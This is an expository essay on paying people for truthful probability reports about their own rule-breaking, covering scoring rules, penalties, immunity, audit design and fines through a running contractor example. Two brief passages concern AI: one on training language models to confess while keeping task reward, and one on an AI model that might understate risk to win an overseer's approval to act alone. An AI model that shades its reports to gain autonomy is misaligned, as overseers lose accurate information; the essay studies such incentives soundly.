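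People are tempted to misreport when they see the figures. A student who knows that the red urn has an 80% chance can write 70% instead. If the urn is blue, her chance of winning rises from 36% to 51%, and if it is red, her chance falls from 96% to 91%. Weighted by probability, the 15-point gain adds 3 points on average and the 5-point loss takes away 4, so she is one point worse off. Writing 70% seems to help her if she compares the gain and loss without weighting them. When the researchers supplied a calculator that did this weighting, answers no longer drifted towards 50%, although many were still false. When they stopped mentioning beliefs and just asked students to pick a pair of chances, most failed to pick the best pair.

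The bias is large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Like the original study, they found that men were more overconfident and that this helped to explain the difference, but only when the figures were left out. The gap in confidence disappeared when they were included. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found that the results on false reporting hold in other settings and tasks. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews many such experiments and concludes that the most popular payment methods discourage truthful answers in practice.

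The client should therefore tell the contractor that an honest number gives her the best chance of the prize, and show the table of chances only to people who ask. This works only if she believes him, and she has much more reason to be suspicious than the students did, because she is reporting her own misconduct.

Plain cash has no equivalent. In November 2026, Liu and Saona worked out which cash rules keep truthful answers optimal at every degree of risk aversion, for people with the kind of utility used in the example above. Apart from special cases at exactly 0 and 100%, such a rule either ignores the answer or pays one fixed amount for being on the right side of 50% and a smaller one for being on the wrong side. Cash can therefore get both a very cautious and a very bold contractor to say only whether a violation is more likely than not. Liu and Saona cite an earlier result by Nicolas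 Lambert that a payer can elicit exact probabilities by randomizing over fixed prizes.

If the client knows how cautious the contractor is, he can adjust the payments instead. Liu and Saona show that the payments must form a proper rule once converted into her utility. If she values a 50% chance of $100 at $34, he could pay about $83 or $35, depending on the outcome, for an answer of 30%, and a certain $60 for an answer of 50%. She then truthfully writes 30%. But if he has misjudged her and she cares only about her average payment, she will write about 12%. Few clients know a contractor's attitude to risk well enough to try this.

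### When the job and the form share a risk

So far the contractor's only risk has come from the form. If the client also deducts $100 from her fee whenever he finds a skipped test, she can use the form as insurance. The deduction doesn't change the best answer for a contractor who cares only about her average pay. But the cautious contractor from the earlier example overstates her guilt to get more money when she loses the $100. Under the quadratic rule, she writes about 58% when she believes 30%. If she is paid in chances of winning a $100 prize, she writes about 63%, because the prize is worth more to her when she has just lost $100.

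Tsakas (2021) describes the general problem in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. The binarized rule removes the effect of caution, but it still assumes that the prize is worth the same to the reporter whether or not the event happened. Tsakas proposes a follow-up choice between two lotteries that reveals whether someone has overstated or understated her belief. This method requires an action that would make the event more likely, such as donating to a candidate's campaign when the question is who will win an election. It is hard to see what such an action would be when the question is whether someone skipped a test last week.

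People respond to such risks, though less than the formulas predict. Armantier and Treich paid two of their groups a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs whenever the event occurred. Participants in these groups stated lower probabilities, especially for likely events, which shifted some of their earnings from the outcome with a bonus to the outcome without one.

People hedge more when the opportunity is obvious. Blanco and colleagues paid some students for both a decision and a guess about other players, and paid others for only one of the two, chosen at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the opportunity was hard to spot, they found no hedging. Of 30 students in each group, 16 cooperated when both tasks paid and 17 when only one did, and the cooperators' guesses were nearly identical in the two groups. They then designed a coordination game that made the opportunity obvious. A player earned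 money if she and her partner chose different letters, and she could insure herself by guessing that her partner would choose the same letter as she had. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students did this with full confidence, compared with 12 of 74 when only one paid. In a questionnaire afterwards, 15 of the 40 explained the trick, compared with two of the 74. Some students understood it but didn't use it, because they expected others to hedge and saw a way to profit from that.

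Paying for only one task, chosen at random, prevents a good result on one from making up for a bad result on the other. A client could toss a coin to decide whether the deduction or the form counts, and double both amounts. He might not like that a skipped test would go unpunished half the time.

Random payment also fails to stop the form from distorting the job. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, give the example of a student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question but knows that one option is wrong. If she is also paid for stating accurately how likely she is to be right, she may do best to pick the wrong option on purpose and state confidently that it is wrong. The contractor is similarly tempted to skip test seven. She earns $100 from the form if she skips the test and admits it, but $79 if she rushes it and expects to be 30% unsure of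 it afterwards.

The client can remove this temptation by deducting K dollars for a skipped test. A truthful contractor with belief p then expects

100 × (1 − p + p²) − K × p,

and this falls as p rises, all the way from 0 to 1, if K is at least $100. From that point on, she never gains by making her own guilt more likely. Unfortunately, this is also the deduction that leads the cautious contractor to write 58%. Smaller sums help. If the form pays at most $20, a deduction of $20 is enough to protect the work, and the same contractor writes about 38%. The price is a weaker incentive, because a flat denial now costs someone with a 30% doubt only $1.80 on average.

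The wording of the question matters too. Pęski and Stewart asked which questions a researcher can pay for without affecting the work. When people earn money for each correct answer on a test, any payment for stating the chance that their score is above some cutoff gives them a reason to change their test answers, but they can be paid to state the score they expect without this problem. By the same logic, a client who pays by the test should ask how many tests the contractor expects to have skipped, not how likely she is to have skipped more than two.

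### "Somewhere between 10% and 60%"

All of this assumes that the contractor has a single probability p. But she may honestly feel that the chance is somewhere between 10% and 60%, and that giving any single number would overstate what she knows. Philosophers and statisticians call such a belief an imprecise probability.

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single real number can be strictly proper for such ranges. To see why, suppose the contractor judges each answer by the lowest average payment it would give at any probability in her range, a common model of caution known as maximin. The client lets her write a range and sets a payment for each combination of range and outcome. Suppose also that "10% to 30%" is the best answer for someone with exactly that range, and that it pays less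 if she skipped a test. Its lowest average payment is then at 30%.

A contractor whose range is 5% to 30% loses nothing by writing "10% to 30%" instead of the truth. Widening the range from 10%–30% to 5%–30% cannot raise the worst average of any answer. The worst case for "10% to 30%" is still at 30%, so its worst average hasn't changed, and no other answer can beat it. If that answer had paid more for a skipped test, the same argument would work with a range that stretched further at the top, so no choice of payments can prevent this.

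The problem arises even without maximin, as long as nobody prefers an answer that pays less whatever happens and a small change in the range makes only a small change in the payments. Each answer sets a pair of payments, one for each value of x. Under a strictly proper score, no answer can pay at least as much as another in both cases, so when one payment rises the other must fall, and all the pairs lie along a single curve. But the two ends of a range can move independently, and no continuous rule can give every range its own point on one curve, so some different ranges must earn the same payments.

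Later proposals each give up one of the conditions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used a score with two parts, in which the second part only breaks ties in the first. This works in theory, but a payment in dollars is a single amount and can't keep the two parts separate. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler's *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016) argues for dropping strictness, so that the truth is one of the best answers but not necessarily the only one. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), by Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet, has the payer choose at random how to turn the range into a single number. Truthful ranges are then the best answers for people who settle their own indecision by the method the payer announces.

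For a form about rule-breaking, it is usually enough to pay for a single probability and let the contractor explain her range in an unpaid comment. If she follows maximin under the quadratic rule, she will report whichever end of her range is nearer to 50%, or 50% itself if the range includes it. "Between 10% and 60%" then becomes 50%, and the client learns very little. But a range often comes from uncertainty about another question. Perhaps the chance is 10% if someone had switched the logger off for maintenance that afternoon and 60% if it was running. If she gives a 60% chance that the logger was off, her overall probability is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. The client can pay for that number, and her comment about the logger tells him what to check.

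### Paying people to find out

She could check the logger herself, and a strictly proper score gives her a reason to. Under the quadratic rule, learning the truth is worth 100 × p × (1 − p) dollars to someone whose belief is p, which is $21 at 30%, $25 at 50% and $4.75 at 5%. Partial evidence is also worth something. Learning whether the logger was off would move her belief from 30% to either 10% or 60%, and would raise her expected pay from $79 to $85. Any evidence that might change her answer raises her expected pay, because the expected pay for a truthful report is a strictly convex function of her belief.

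Paying generously for "unsure" weakens this incentive. If the "unsure" box pays $90, our contractor ticks it, and checking the log can gain her only $10. If it pays $70 or less, checking gains her $30. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022), which is about grading students, describes the cheapest scheme for getting someone who starts at 50% to investigate. A right answer earns the full amount, "unsure" earns half of it and a wrong answer earns nothing. If checking the log takes $20 worth of time and settles the matter in 80% of cases, paying $50 for a right answer and $25 for "unsure" is just enough to make checking worthwhile. But when "unsure" earns half pay, anyone who leans even slightly towards yes or no prefers to guess. To hear these people's doubts, a client has to pay more for "unsure", which gives them less reason to investigate.

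Caution can either strengthen or weaken the motive to investigate. In an example from Liu and Saona, someone who thinks two sides are equally likely to be correct can win a prize for naming the right one, and can first pay for a signal that is right three times in four. If the prize is scaled to $100, the signal is worth $25 to a person who cares only about the average payoff, about $26 to a moderately cautious person and almost nothing to an extremely cautious one.

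Punishment can give the contractor a reason not to look at the log. A $500 deduction for any skipped test doesn't discourage looking, because she pays it either way. But many laws punish knowing violations more harshly than innocent ones. Suppose the client deducts a further $200 if the contractor knew about the skipped test. Looking gives her a 30% chance of learning that the test was skipped, which adds $60 to her expected penalty. She earns only $21 on the form for looking, so she is better off not doing it. Any surcharge above $70 has this effect, and the client loses both her investigation and her admission.

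In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico study the same problem in firms that audit their own compliance with environmental law. They start from the complaint that firms audit themselves too rarely because they fear regulators will use the findings against them. The regulator wants firms both to look for violations and to avoid committing them. Lowering all fines would make it less risky to look, but also cheaper to pollute. They show that a regulator can get both incentives right by making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. In the contractor's case, the client could drop the surcharge and deduct $500 for a skipped test if the contractor never checked the log, or $430 if she did. Checking the log would then be worth $21 to her from the form and another $21 from the smaller expected deduction.

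A regulator can rarely see how hard a firm has looked for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider three signs of effort that a regulator can see: how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and whether the firm corrected it. The EPA uses a version of this approach. For firms that meet its other conditions, it waives the whole punitive part of the penalty if they found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of that part if they found it some other way. The larger discount rewards a firm for having an audit procedure, which is easier to verify than effort, but the firm can still run its audits where it expects to find only minor violations.

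## Separating payment for the report from punishment for the act

So far the contractor has kept her $5,000 whatever she wrote on the form, and every deduction has depended on what she did or how she checked it. Most people who report their own misconduct also risk being punished for admitting it. The client may fine a contractor who admits a violation, stop hiring her, or pass the form to a regulator. She then benefits from denying the violation, and the payment for accuracy has to outweigh that benefit.

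### A penalty on the answer or on the fact

Suppose the client charges the contractor 40 × q dollars for what she admits, so a certain admission costs her $40 and a 30% admission costs her $12. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport already costs her 100 × (p − q)² on average. She therefore chooses q to make

100 × (p − q)² + 40q

as small as possible. As q rises, this sum changes at the rate 40 − 200 × (p − q), which is zero when q = p − 0.2. The contractor who believes 30% writes 10%, which costs her $4 in accuracy and saves her $8 in penalties. Anyone who believes 20% or less writes 0.

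Now suppose he instead charges her $40 if the repeat tests show that she skipped a test and nothing if they don't, which is 40 × x dollars. She expects to pay 40 × p, or $12, whatever she writes. Her best answer is therefore still 30%, as it would be with any deduction that depends only on x.

| Stated probability | Expected pay with a penalty of 40 × q | Expected pay with a penalty of 40 × x |
|---|---|---|
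| 0 | $70 | $58 |
| 10% | $71 | $63 |
| 20% | $70 | $66 |
| 30% | $67 | $67 |
| 40% | $62 | $66 |

A penalty tied to the contractor's report moves her best answer away from the truth. The client can keep the truthful answer best by tying the penalty to established facts instead. This isn't more lenient, because an honest contractor pays the same on average under both penalties, whatever her belief.

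The client can shrink the distortion by paying more for accuracy. If the form pays up to $1,000, the penalty of 40 × q shifts her answer by two points instead of 20. But he can't remove the distortion this way. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) consider a payer who knows only an upper limit on the reporters' stakes. They prove that if his decision depends on the reports at all, then under any payment scheme some beliefs lead him to the wrong decision. The error is at least proportional to the stakes divided by his budget.

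In the main example, a city asks climate scientists how likely a hurricane is before spending money on flood barriers, and some of the scientists own property that the barriers would devalue. The city can reduce the error by asking more scientists, but a client can't do the same when asking what one contractor remembers about one afternoon.

If the maker of a faulty gauge offers the contractor money to keep quiet, though, the payment for accuracy means the bribe has to be larger. Wüthrich and colleagues show that above a certain budget for accuracy payments, a rational briber stops making offers.

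### When the admission is the evidence

A penalty on the facts affects her answer if the chance of establishing x depends on what she writes. Suppose the client learns what happened from the repeat tests and uses them to score the form, but the contract lets him deduct $500 only for a violation he can prove to an arbitrator. If she skipped a test, he can prove it half the time without her help. A written admission of 100% raises that chance to 60%, and a lower stated percentage raises it proportionally less.

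The deduction still falls only on people who broke the rule, but each extra point of q now makes the deduction more likely. A contractor's best answer therefore drops to three quarters of p, so she writes 22.5% when she believes 30%. If a full admission raised the chance of proof from 50% to 90%, the best answer would be 0 for everyone, including a contractor who knows she skipped the test.

Sometimes the admission is the client's only evidence. Suppose he can afford to repeat the tests on only one job in four, and pays for the form only on those jobs. He deducts $500 for any violation he finds or the contractor admits. If she skipped a test and denies it, she expects to lose $125. If she admits it, she loses $500 for certain and expects $25 for the form, so she denies it. If he deducts the $500 only when the repeat tests find the violation, she expects to lose $125 either way, and the $25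 makes admitting it the better choice.

He can raise the $25 back to $100 by paying four times as much on the forms he checks. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes the same correction in work by Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and others. In that work, a payer gets forecasts about several possible actions but will take only one. The payer chooses the action partly at random and divides each score by the probability of taking that action. On average, he then pays as much for each forecast as he would if he could test them all.

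The client should choose which jobs to check before he reads the forms, and he should never use an admission as proof, so that the chance of a finding doesn't depend on the form. Lovén and Tarkoma use the term "domain separation" for the complete version of this, in which the report affects the accuracy payment and nothing else the reporter cares about. Of the four remedies they consider, only this one fully restores truthful reporting. Developers who train language models to confess use a form of it when they let the model keep its task reward whatever it confesses.

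Separation means the client can't use the forms to decide which contractors to investigate, though he may have wanted them for that purpose. He can still act on them in ways that don't penalize the contractor. For example, if she states 30% for test seven, he can repeat that test at his own expense and not hold the result against her.

### Paying for the harm that an honest answer does

Some useful responses to a report are bound to hurt the reporter. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) models an expert who cares which decision her forecast leads to. In the running example, a company's strategy chief asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell, and funds the research if her answer is above a threshold. The division head gains influence if the research goes ahead, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

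Boutilier's remedy is to pay her a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to her. Let d(q) be the decision that the payer takes when she reports q, and let b(d, x) be the value of decision d to her when the truth is x. The payment is

C(q, x) = S(q, x) − b(d(q), x).

She also receives b from the decision, so the two amounts cancel and leave her with S. Boutilier proved that every payment making the truth her best answer has this form, for some proper score S.

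Suppose the client sends a crew to repeat the tests whenever the contractor states 20% or more, and each visit costs the contractor $30 in lost time. Without compensation, she will write just under 20% if the amount she expects to lose by reporting inaccurately, 100 × (p − 0.2)², is less than $30, where p is her true belief. This holds for any p from 20% to about 75%. If the client pays her $30 for each visit, she has no reason to avoid one, and she writes what she believes.

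The client could instead deduct $30 whenever he doesn't send a crew, because only the difference between the two cases matters. This costs him less, but it leaves every contractor $30 worse off, and some may refuse to fill in the form. Boutilier's strictest test of willingness requires that an honest reporter do at least as well as she would if she said nothing and got her preferred decision. The contractor prefers no crew, which is worth nothing extra to her. She expects at least $75 from the score for an honest report, or $45 after the $30 deduction, so she passes the test. For stakes above $75, the client has to add money or make the form compulsory.

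She doesn't need to know the 20% threshold in advance. The client can announce the score and promise to compensate her for whatever decision he makes, as long as she can check afterwards what he did. Keeping the threshold secret without compensating her would make lying less attractive, since she wouldn't know how much to distort her answer, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to lie.

But he has to know what a visit costs her. If he pays $30 and the true cost is $34, the missing $4 makes everyone with a belief between 20% and 40% write just under 20%. Boutilier shows that if the client can place every stake within a range δ dollars wide, and always compensates at the same point in the range, nobody can gain more than δ by lying. Under the $100 quadratic rule, nobody then moves her answer by more than the square root of δ/100, which is 20 percentage points when δ is $4.

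The people with the most reason to lie are also close to the threshold, where the client is nearly indifferent between decisions. Boutilier suggests a score that penalizes misreports most heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision would cause a large loss. The payment rule from Wüthrich and colleagues follows the same principle, and for a broad family of decisions its error is close to the smallest that any scheme can achieve.

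### Setting the bar where pretending stops paying

Lovén and Tarkoma study a payer who can't compensate anyone, takes the scoring rule as given, and chooses only which reports to approve. In one of their applications, an AI model reports how likely an action is to succeed, and its overseer lets it act alone if the reported likelihood is high enough.

Suppose repeating the tests would cost the client $400, and accepting a job with a skipped test would cost him $1,000. He should sign off the job if the chance of a skipped test is below 40% and repeat the tests if it is higher. A sign-off is worth $9 to the contractor because it saves her a trip to let the crew in.

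The payer wants to approve everyone below 40% and nobody above. A rule that makes the chance of approval a straight-line function of the report can't do this. Under the quadratic score, such a rule shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, as the penalty of 40 × q did, so the chance of approval changes gradually with belief instead of jumping at 40%. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that the payer's best rule is never a straight line, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the reporter. So the payer himself causes false reports by trying to make the best use of what people report. If he ignored the form when deciding whom to approve, he would get truthful answers but make no use of them.

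Suppose the client takes the forms at face value and signs off every job with a stated probability of 40% or less. A contractor who believes 50% will write 40%, which costs her $1 in accuracy and gains her $9. Contractors who believe anything up to 70% will do the same, because the loss in accuracy doesn't reach $9 until that point (100 × 0.3² = 9). The client then approves many jobs he should have checked.

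The client should instead ask how far a borderline contractor would understate the probability to get a sign-off. If she believes it is 40% and reports r, she loses $100 × (0.4 − r)² of her payment for accuracy. At r = 10%, she loses $9, which is exactly what approval is worth to her. Lovén and Tarkoma call this break-even answer the reserve report. The client should sign off only the jobs with a stated probability of 10% or less.

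| Belief | What she writes if the bar is at 40% | What the client does | What she writes if the bar is at 10% | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Signs off | 5% | Signs off |
| 30% | 30% | Signs off | 10% | Signs off |
| 50% | 40% | Signs off | 50% | Repeats the tests |
| 65% | 40% | Signs off | 65% | Repeats the tests |
| 80% | 80% | Repeats the tests | 80% | Repeats the tests |

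With the bar at 10%, everyone with a belief between 10% and 40% writes exactly 10%. These answers are false, but the client makes the same decisions he would make if he knew what everyone believed.

To find the right bar, he needs to know his own break-even point, the scoring rule and how much a sign-off is worth to her. He doesn't need to know how many contractors skip tests. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with Roger Myerson's theory of auctions, in which a seller can't set the best minimum price without knowing how buyers' valuations are distributed. But if he thinks a sign-off is worth $9 to her and it is actually worth $16, a bar at 10% lets through everyone up to 50%.

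The cut-off can be gradual. The client could sign off every job at 10% or less and let the chance of a sign-off fall steadily to zero at 25%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this is the gentlest slope that still sorts everyone correctly. With a gentler slope, some people with beliefs just under 40% would write a figure above 10% and sometimes miss a sign-off they should have had.

If the client could charge $9 for a sign-off, as Boutilier's rule implies, the contractor would answer truthfully and the client could set the threshold at 40%. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the client's decisions would be no better, but the reported numbers would be accurate, which matters if anyone else uses them. For example, a building inspector who reads "10%" on a form from someone who believes 35% will underestimate the danger.

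The reserve report works only when the stakes are small. The lowest number a borderline contractor can write is 0, and writing it costs her $16 of her accuracy payment. If a sign-off is worth more than $16, no bar separates the two groups. If her whole $5,000 fee depended on the sign-off, the form would have to pay up to $31,250 for a bar to work, more than six times her fee.

### Offending in order to confess

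A scheme that produces truthful reports can still encourage violations. The quadratic rule pays as much for certain guilt as for certain innocence, so a contractor who expects to be 30% unsure about test seven can gain $21 by skipping it on purpose.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that advisers face a similar temptation. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely results, while a bad plan is certain to end badly. Under a quadratic score, an adviser who forecasts honestly expects a score four times as high for recommending the bad plan, because its result is easier to predict.

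In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo worried that a prediction market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They characterized all the proper scoring rules that never reward actions harmful to the payer, and called these rules principal-aligned.

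For a yes-or-no question about wrongdoing, a truthful reporter expects to be paid G(p), where p is the probability that she is guilty. If G never rises as p rises, she never gains by making her own guilt more likely. The slope of G at q is S(q, 1) − S(q, 0). The client can therefore test a payment rule by checking that, for each possible answer, it never pays more if she did wrong than if she didn't.

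The quadratic rule fails this test for every answer above 50%. An answer of 70%, for example, pays $91 if she skipped a test and $51 if she didn't. The gap is 100 × (2q − 1), which never exceeds $100, so deducting $100 for every skipped test removes the temptation. A correct denial then earns $100, a correct admission earns nothing, and a confident false denial costs her $100.

Such a repair costs more when several people report. Shi and colleagues found that with n reporters, a principal-aligned scheme can cost the payer on the order of n times as much as one that isn't. Hanson's prediction market helps explain why. It pays each forecaster their score minus the previous forecaster's, so most of the payments cancel and the payer never pays more than one person's score in total.

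But the subtraction can make a worker hope for a violation. Suppose ten workers take turns updating the forecast while the job is still going on. If one worker raises it from 10% to 60%, he gains $65 if a test turns out to have been skipped and loses $35 if not. He is therefore $100 better off if a test is skipped, and he may be able to skip one himself. To avoid this, the client has to give up the subtraction and pay the ten workers separately.

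A fair comparison of costs also has to hold the strength of the incentive fixed, because a payer can make any scheme cheaper by shrinking the payments. Shi and colleagues' published erratum corrects the paper's definition of this strength. A rule now provides an incentive of c if, for any answer that a lazy reporter might give every time, there is some belief for which the truth pays at least c more. The $100 quadratic rule provides an incentive of $25. Someone who always writes 50% loses $25 when she is certain of the truth, and any other fixed answer loses more than that at one of the two extremes, a belief of 0% or a belief of 100%.

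Oesterheld and Conitzer reached a related conclusion about paying advisers who recommend a decision and forecast its result. A proper payment amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the payer's project. No adviser may hold a position that gains when the project fails, as a short-seller gains when a company's stock falls. They also found that such a scheme can't strictly reward accurate forecasts of anything except the expected value of the recommended plan.

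Besides deductions, what employees gain or lose from working hard can keep bets from changing how they work. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, modelled two employees who work on a project and also bet on whether it will succeed. If the amount they gain or lose from working hard is within a certain range, they work exactly as they would without the market and forecast truthfully. If they neither gain nor lose from it, the bets may affect how hard they work.

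A small cost is enough to cancel the contractor's $21 gain from skipping the test on purpose. If being guilty costs her $30, skipping the test raises her expected cost from $9 to $30. Professional pride might be worth that much to her, but it protects the work only if she would be bothered by having skipped the test. Pride will make her deny it if she is bothered only by the admission.

### What immunity costs

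The contractor can usually gain far more by cutting corners than by manipulating the form. Suppose skipping a test saves her $200 in labour. If the client checks every job, a deduction of $200 removes the gain. If he checks only a fraction a of the jobs and deducts K dollars when he finds a skipped test, she pays a × K on average for each test she skips, so K has to be at least 200/a. This is $800 if he checks one job in four, $2,000 if he checks one in ten, and $10,000 if he checks one in fifty. He may never be able to collect $10,000, which is twice the price of the job.

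A smaller deduction is enough to deter rushing. Suppose rushing saves her $50 and leaves a 30% chance that she missed a test. Being unsure already costs her $21 on the form, so the expected deduction has to cover the other $29. She pays the deduction only if she missed a test, so a × K must be at least $29 / 0.3, or about $97. If he checks one job in four, K must be about $390.

Suppose the client checks one job in four, deducts $1,000 for a skipped test and pays four times the usual amount on the forms he checks. Under full immunity, he deducts nothing from anyone who admits a violation, even if he finds it himself. Under partial separation, he deducts $1,000 if his own check finds a violation, whatever the contractor wrote on the form, but never uses the form against her. The table compares these policies with treating every admission as proof. It shows what the contractor can expect on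 top of her fee, including the $200 she saves by skipping a test.

| What the client does with an admission | She runs every test | She skips one and admits it | She skips one and denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as proof | $100 | −$700 | −$50 |
| Grants full immunity | $100 | $300 | −$50 |
| Keeps it separate | $100 | $50 | −$50 |

If admissions count as proof, skipping a test leaves her $150 worse off than running every test, but she will always deny having skipped one. Full immunity makes admission much better for her than denial, but also makes skipping a test $200 more profitable than doing the work. A larger deduction wouldn't help, because nobody who admits a violation pays it.

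Under partial separation, she does best to run every test, and if she skips one, she does best to admit it. But skipping a test now costs her only $50, not $150, because she earns the $100 for accuracy if she admits it. The client can restore the lost deterrence by raising the deduction from $1,000 to $1,400. He also has to refrain from punishing her for violations she admits on the three quarters of jobs that he doesn't check.

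Full immunity causes another problem when people are unsure whether they did wrong, because the client has to decide how much doubt counts as an admission. If he grants immunity to anyone who reports at least a 50% chance of guilt, everyone who puts the chance between about 7% and 50% will write 50% to escape the deduction. If he grants it for any doubt at all, anyone less than certain of her innocence can escape the deduction by writing 1%. Partial separation avoids this problem, and a contractor who thinks the chance is 30% still does best by writing 30%.

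Immunity reduces deterrence less when most violations are accidents, because people don't weigh the gains from an accident. It still weakens the incentive to be careful. A contractor with immunity for whatever she missed will rush if rushing saves her $50 and she loses only $21 on the form.

Partial separation depends on the contractor trusting the client, who will be tempted to use an admission against her once he has read it. In the example, admitting a skipped test is worth $100 more to her than denying it. If she thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that he will break his promise and deduct $1,000 on a job he didn't check, she is better off denying it. He can reassure her by having a third party hold the forms until he has chosen which jobs to check and settled the deductions.

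## Setting audits, fines and discounts so that the guilty admit and the innocent do not

Few authorities could promise never to hold an admission against the person who made it. A tax office or an environmental agency normally penalizes what people confess to, so the most it can offer is a smaller penalty than the one they risk by keeping quiet. The client's repeat tests have always given the right answer so far, but real inspectors miss violations and sometimes report ones that never happened.

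Someone who admits a violation pays a reduced fine for certain, while someone who denies it risks an audit and a larger fine. Economists worked out the terms of this bargain twice in the early 1990s. Arun Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, studied firms whose pollution depends partly on chance. Kaplow and Shavell, working independently, studied people deciding whether to commit a harmful act they would gain from.

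### The range of workable fines

Suppose the client drops the payment for accuracy and uses only fines. The form has two boxes, "yes" and "no". A contractor who ticks "yes" pays a reduced fine, and the client doesn't audit her. If she ticks "no", he audits her job with a probability of 20%. An audit finds a real violation 80% of the time, and the full fine is $1,000. A contractor who skipped a test and denies it therefore expects to pay

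0.2 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $160.

She will admit it if the reduced fine is below $160.

Suppose audits also wrongly find a violation in 10% of the jobs where the contractor ran every test. An honest denial then costs her 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $20 on average. If the reduced fine is below $20, she saves money on average by confessing to something she didn't do. The client must therefore set the reduced fine between $20 and $160.

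A contractor who is unsure whether she is guilty compares the same two costs. In this example, the reduced fine for admitting is $80, and p is the probability she assigns to being guilty. If audits never convicted an innocent contractor, denying would cost her an average of $160 × p, so she would admit when p was above 50%. With wrongful convictions, denying costs an average of $20 + $140 × p, so she admits when p is above about 43%. The fine works like one of the small bets from which Schervish built every proper scoring rule, because the client learns from her choice only whether p is above or below that threshold.

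| Reduced fine | Who admits | Extra cost of skipping a test on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Everyone, innocent or guilty | $0 |
| $34 | Anyone above 10% | $14 |
| $62 | Anyone above 30% | $42 |
| $80 | Anyone above 43% | $60 |
| $125 | Anyone above 75% | $105 |
| $159 | Anyone above 99% | $139 |
| $170 | Nobody | $140 |

The last column shows how much more a contractor expects to pay in fines if she skips a test than if she runs them all. A low reduced fine leads contractors who are unsure of their guilt to admit it, but it also weakens the deterrent against skipping tests. A reduced fine of $159 keeps almost all of the deterrence, but only contractors who are almost certain of their guilt admit it.

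If the client can threaten a larger fine, he can get people to admit and also discourage them from skipping tests. With a full fine of $2,333 and a reduced fine of $187, people still admit from 43% upward, and the extra cost of skipping a test is back to $140. But a contractor who is wrongly convicted now pays $2,333.

He could also add a third box, "unsure". A contractor who ticks it would pay $30 and have a 10% chance of an audit, with the same full fine if the audit goes against her. If she thinks an audit would go against her with probability p, ticking "unsure" costs her 40 + 70 × p dollars on average. With the reduced fine for "yes" still at $80, "unsure" is the cheapest box for anyone whose p is between about 29% and 57%. The contractor who puts p at 30% expects to pay $61 if she ticks "unsure" and $62 if she ticks "no".

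Kaplow and Shavell found a similar pattern for violations of different sizes. Under their best scheme, the authority audits people who deny everything most often, people who admit a lesser violation less often, and people who admit the worst violation not at all. Auditing people who admit a lesser violation deters serious offenders from making a false, smaller confession. Suppose the reduced fine for confessing is $40 for late paperwork and $160 for a skipped test. A contractor who skipped a test could save $120 by confessing only to late paperwork. If she would lose another $960 when an audit found the skipped test, the client would have to audit at least 12.5% of the people who admit late paperwork to remove that advantage, compared with the 20% he audits among those who deny everything.

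### What the payer saves

The discount first saves money on audits. Suppose the client deals with 1,000 contractors, of whom 100 skipped a test, and each audit costs him $400. If he offers no discount, nobody admits anything and he audits a fifth of the jobs, or 200. If he sets the reduced fine just below $160, the 100 guilty contractors admit it. He then audits a fifth of the other 900, or 180, and saves $8,000.

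The discount need not weaken deterrence. Without it, audits catch 16 of the 100 guilty contractors, and those 16 pay $16,000 in total. With it, all 100 pay about $160 each, which adds up to about the same amount. A contractor deciding whether to skip a test can expect to pay the same on average either way, so the discount gives her no new reason to skip it.

The second saving is that offenders who report themselves no longer bear risk. A guilty contractor who keeps quiet has a 16% chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $160. If she dislikes risk, she might pay $200 to avoid that chance. The client can then charge people like her up to $200 for admitting a violation, and they will still admit it and be deterred as much as before. The worry that offenders bear without self-reporting benefits nobody, so Kaplow and Shavell count removing it as a benefit to society.

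Prison makes the saving larger, because it costs society money as well as hurting the prisoner. Suppose a conviction would take all of an offender's $1,000 in savings and send her to prison, and she would pay another $4,000, if she had it, to avoid prison. If the chance of conviction is 10%, she expects to lose the equivalent of $500. The state can instead take $500 in cash from everyone who confesses and imprison none of them. It must still threaten to imprison offenders who don't confess, but the guilty all confess.

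Mistakes in audits make self-reports more valuable to the client. If audits were perfect, he could make skipping a test cost an extra $160 by auditing 16% of denials. With the error rates above, he has to audit about 23% to get the same deterrence. Each admission therefore saves him $91 in expected audit costs instead of $64.

Self-reporting also raises the cost of collecting fines, because the client collects from every guilty contractor instead of the 16% he would have caught. If collecting one fine costs him more than about $95, he loses more on collection than he saves on audits. Kaplow and Shavell give collection costs as one reason nobody asks drivers to report their own illegal left turns. Another is that a police officer at a junction watches every driver who passes, so one driver's confession doesn't reduce the number of officers needed.

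A confession saves the most when the authority knows that somebody broke a rule but not who. If the client finds a wrecked gauge that five contractors had used, one admission spares him the whole investigation. The discount for confessing should be large while he has little evidence, because a culprit who stays silent will probably escape, and small once he has plenty.

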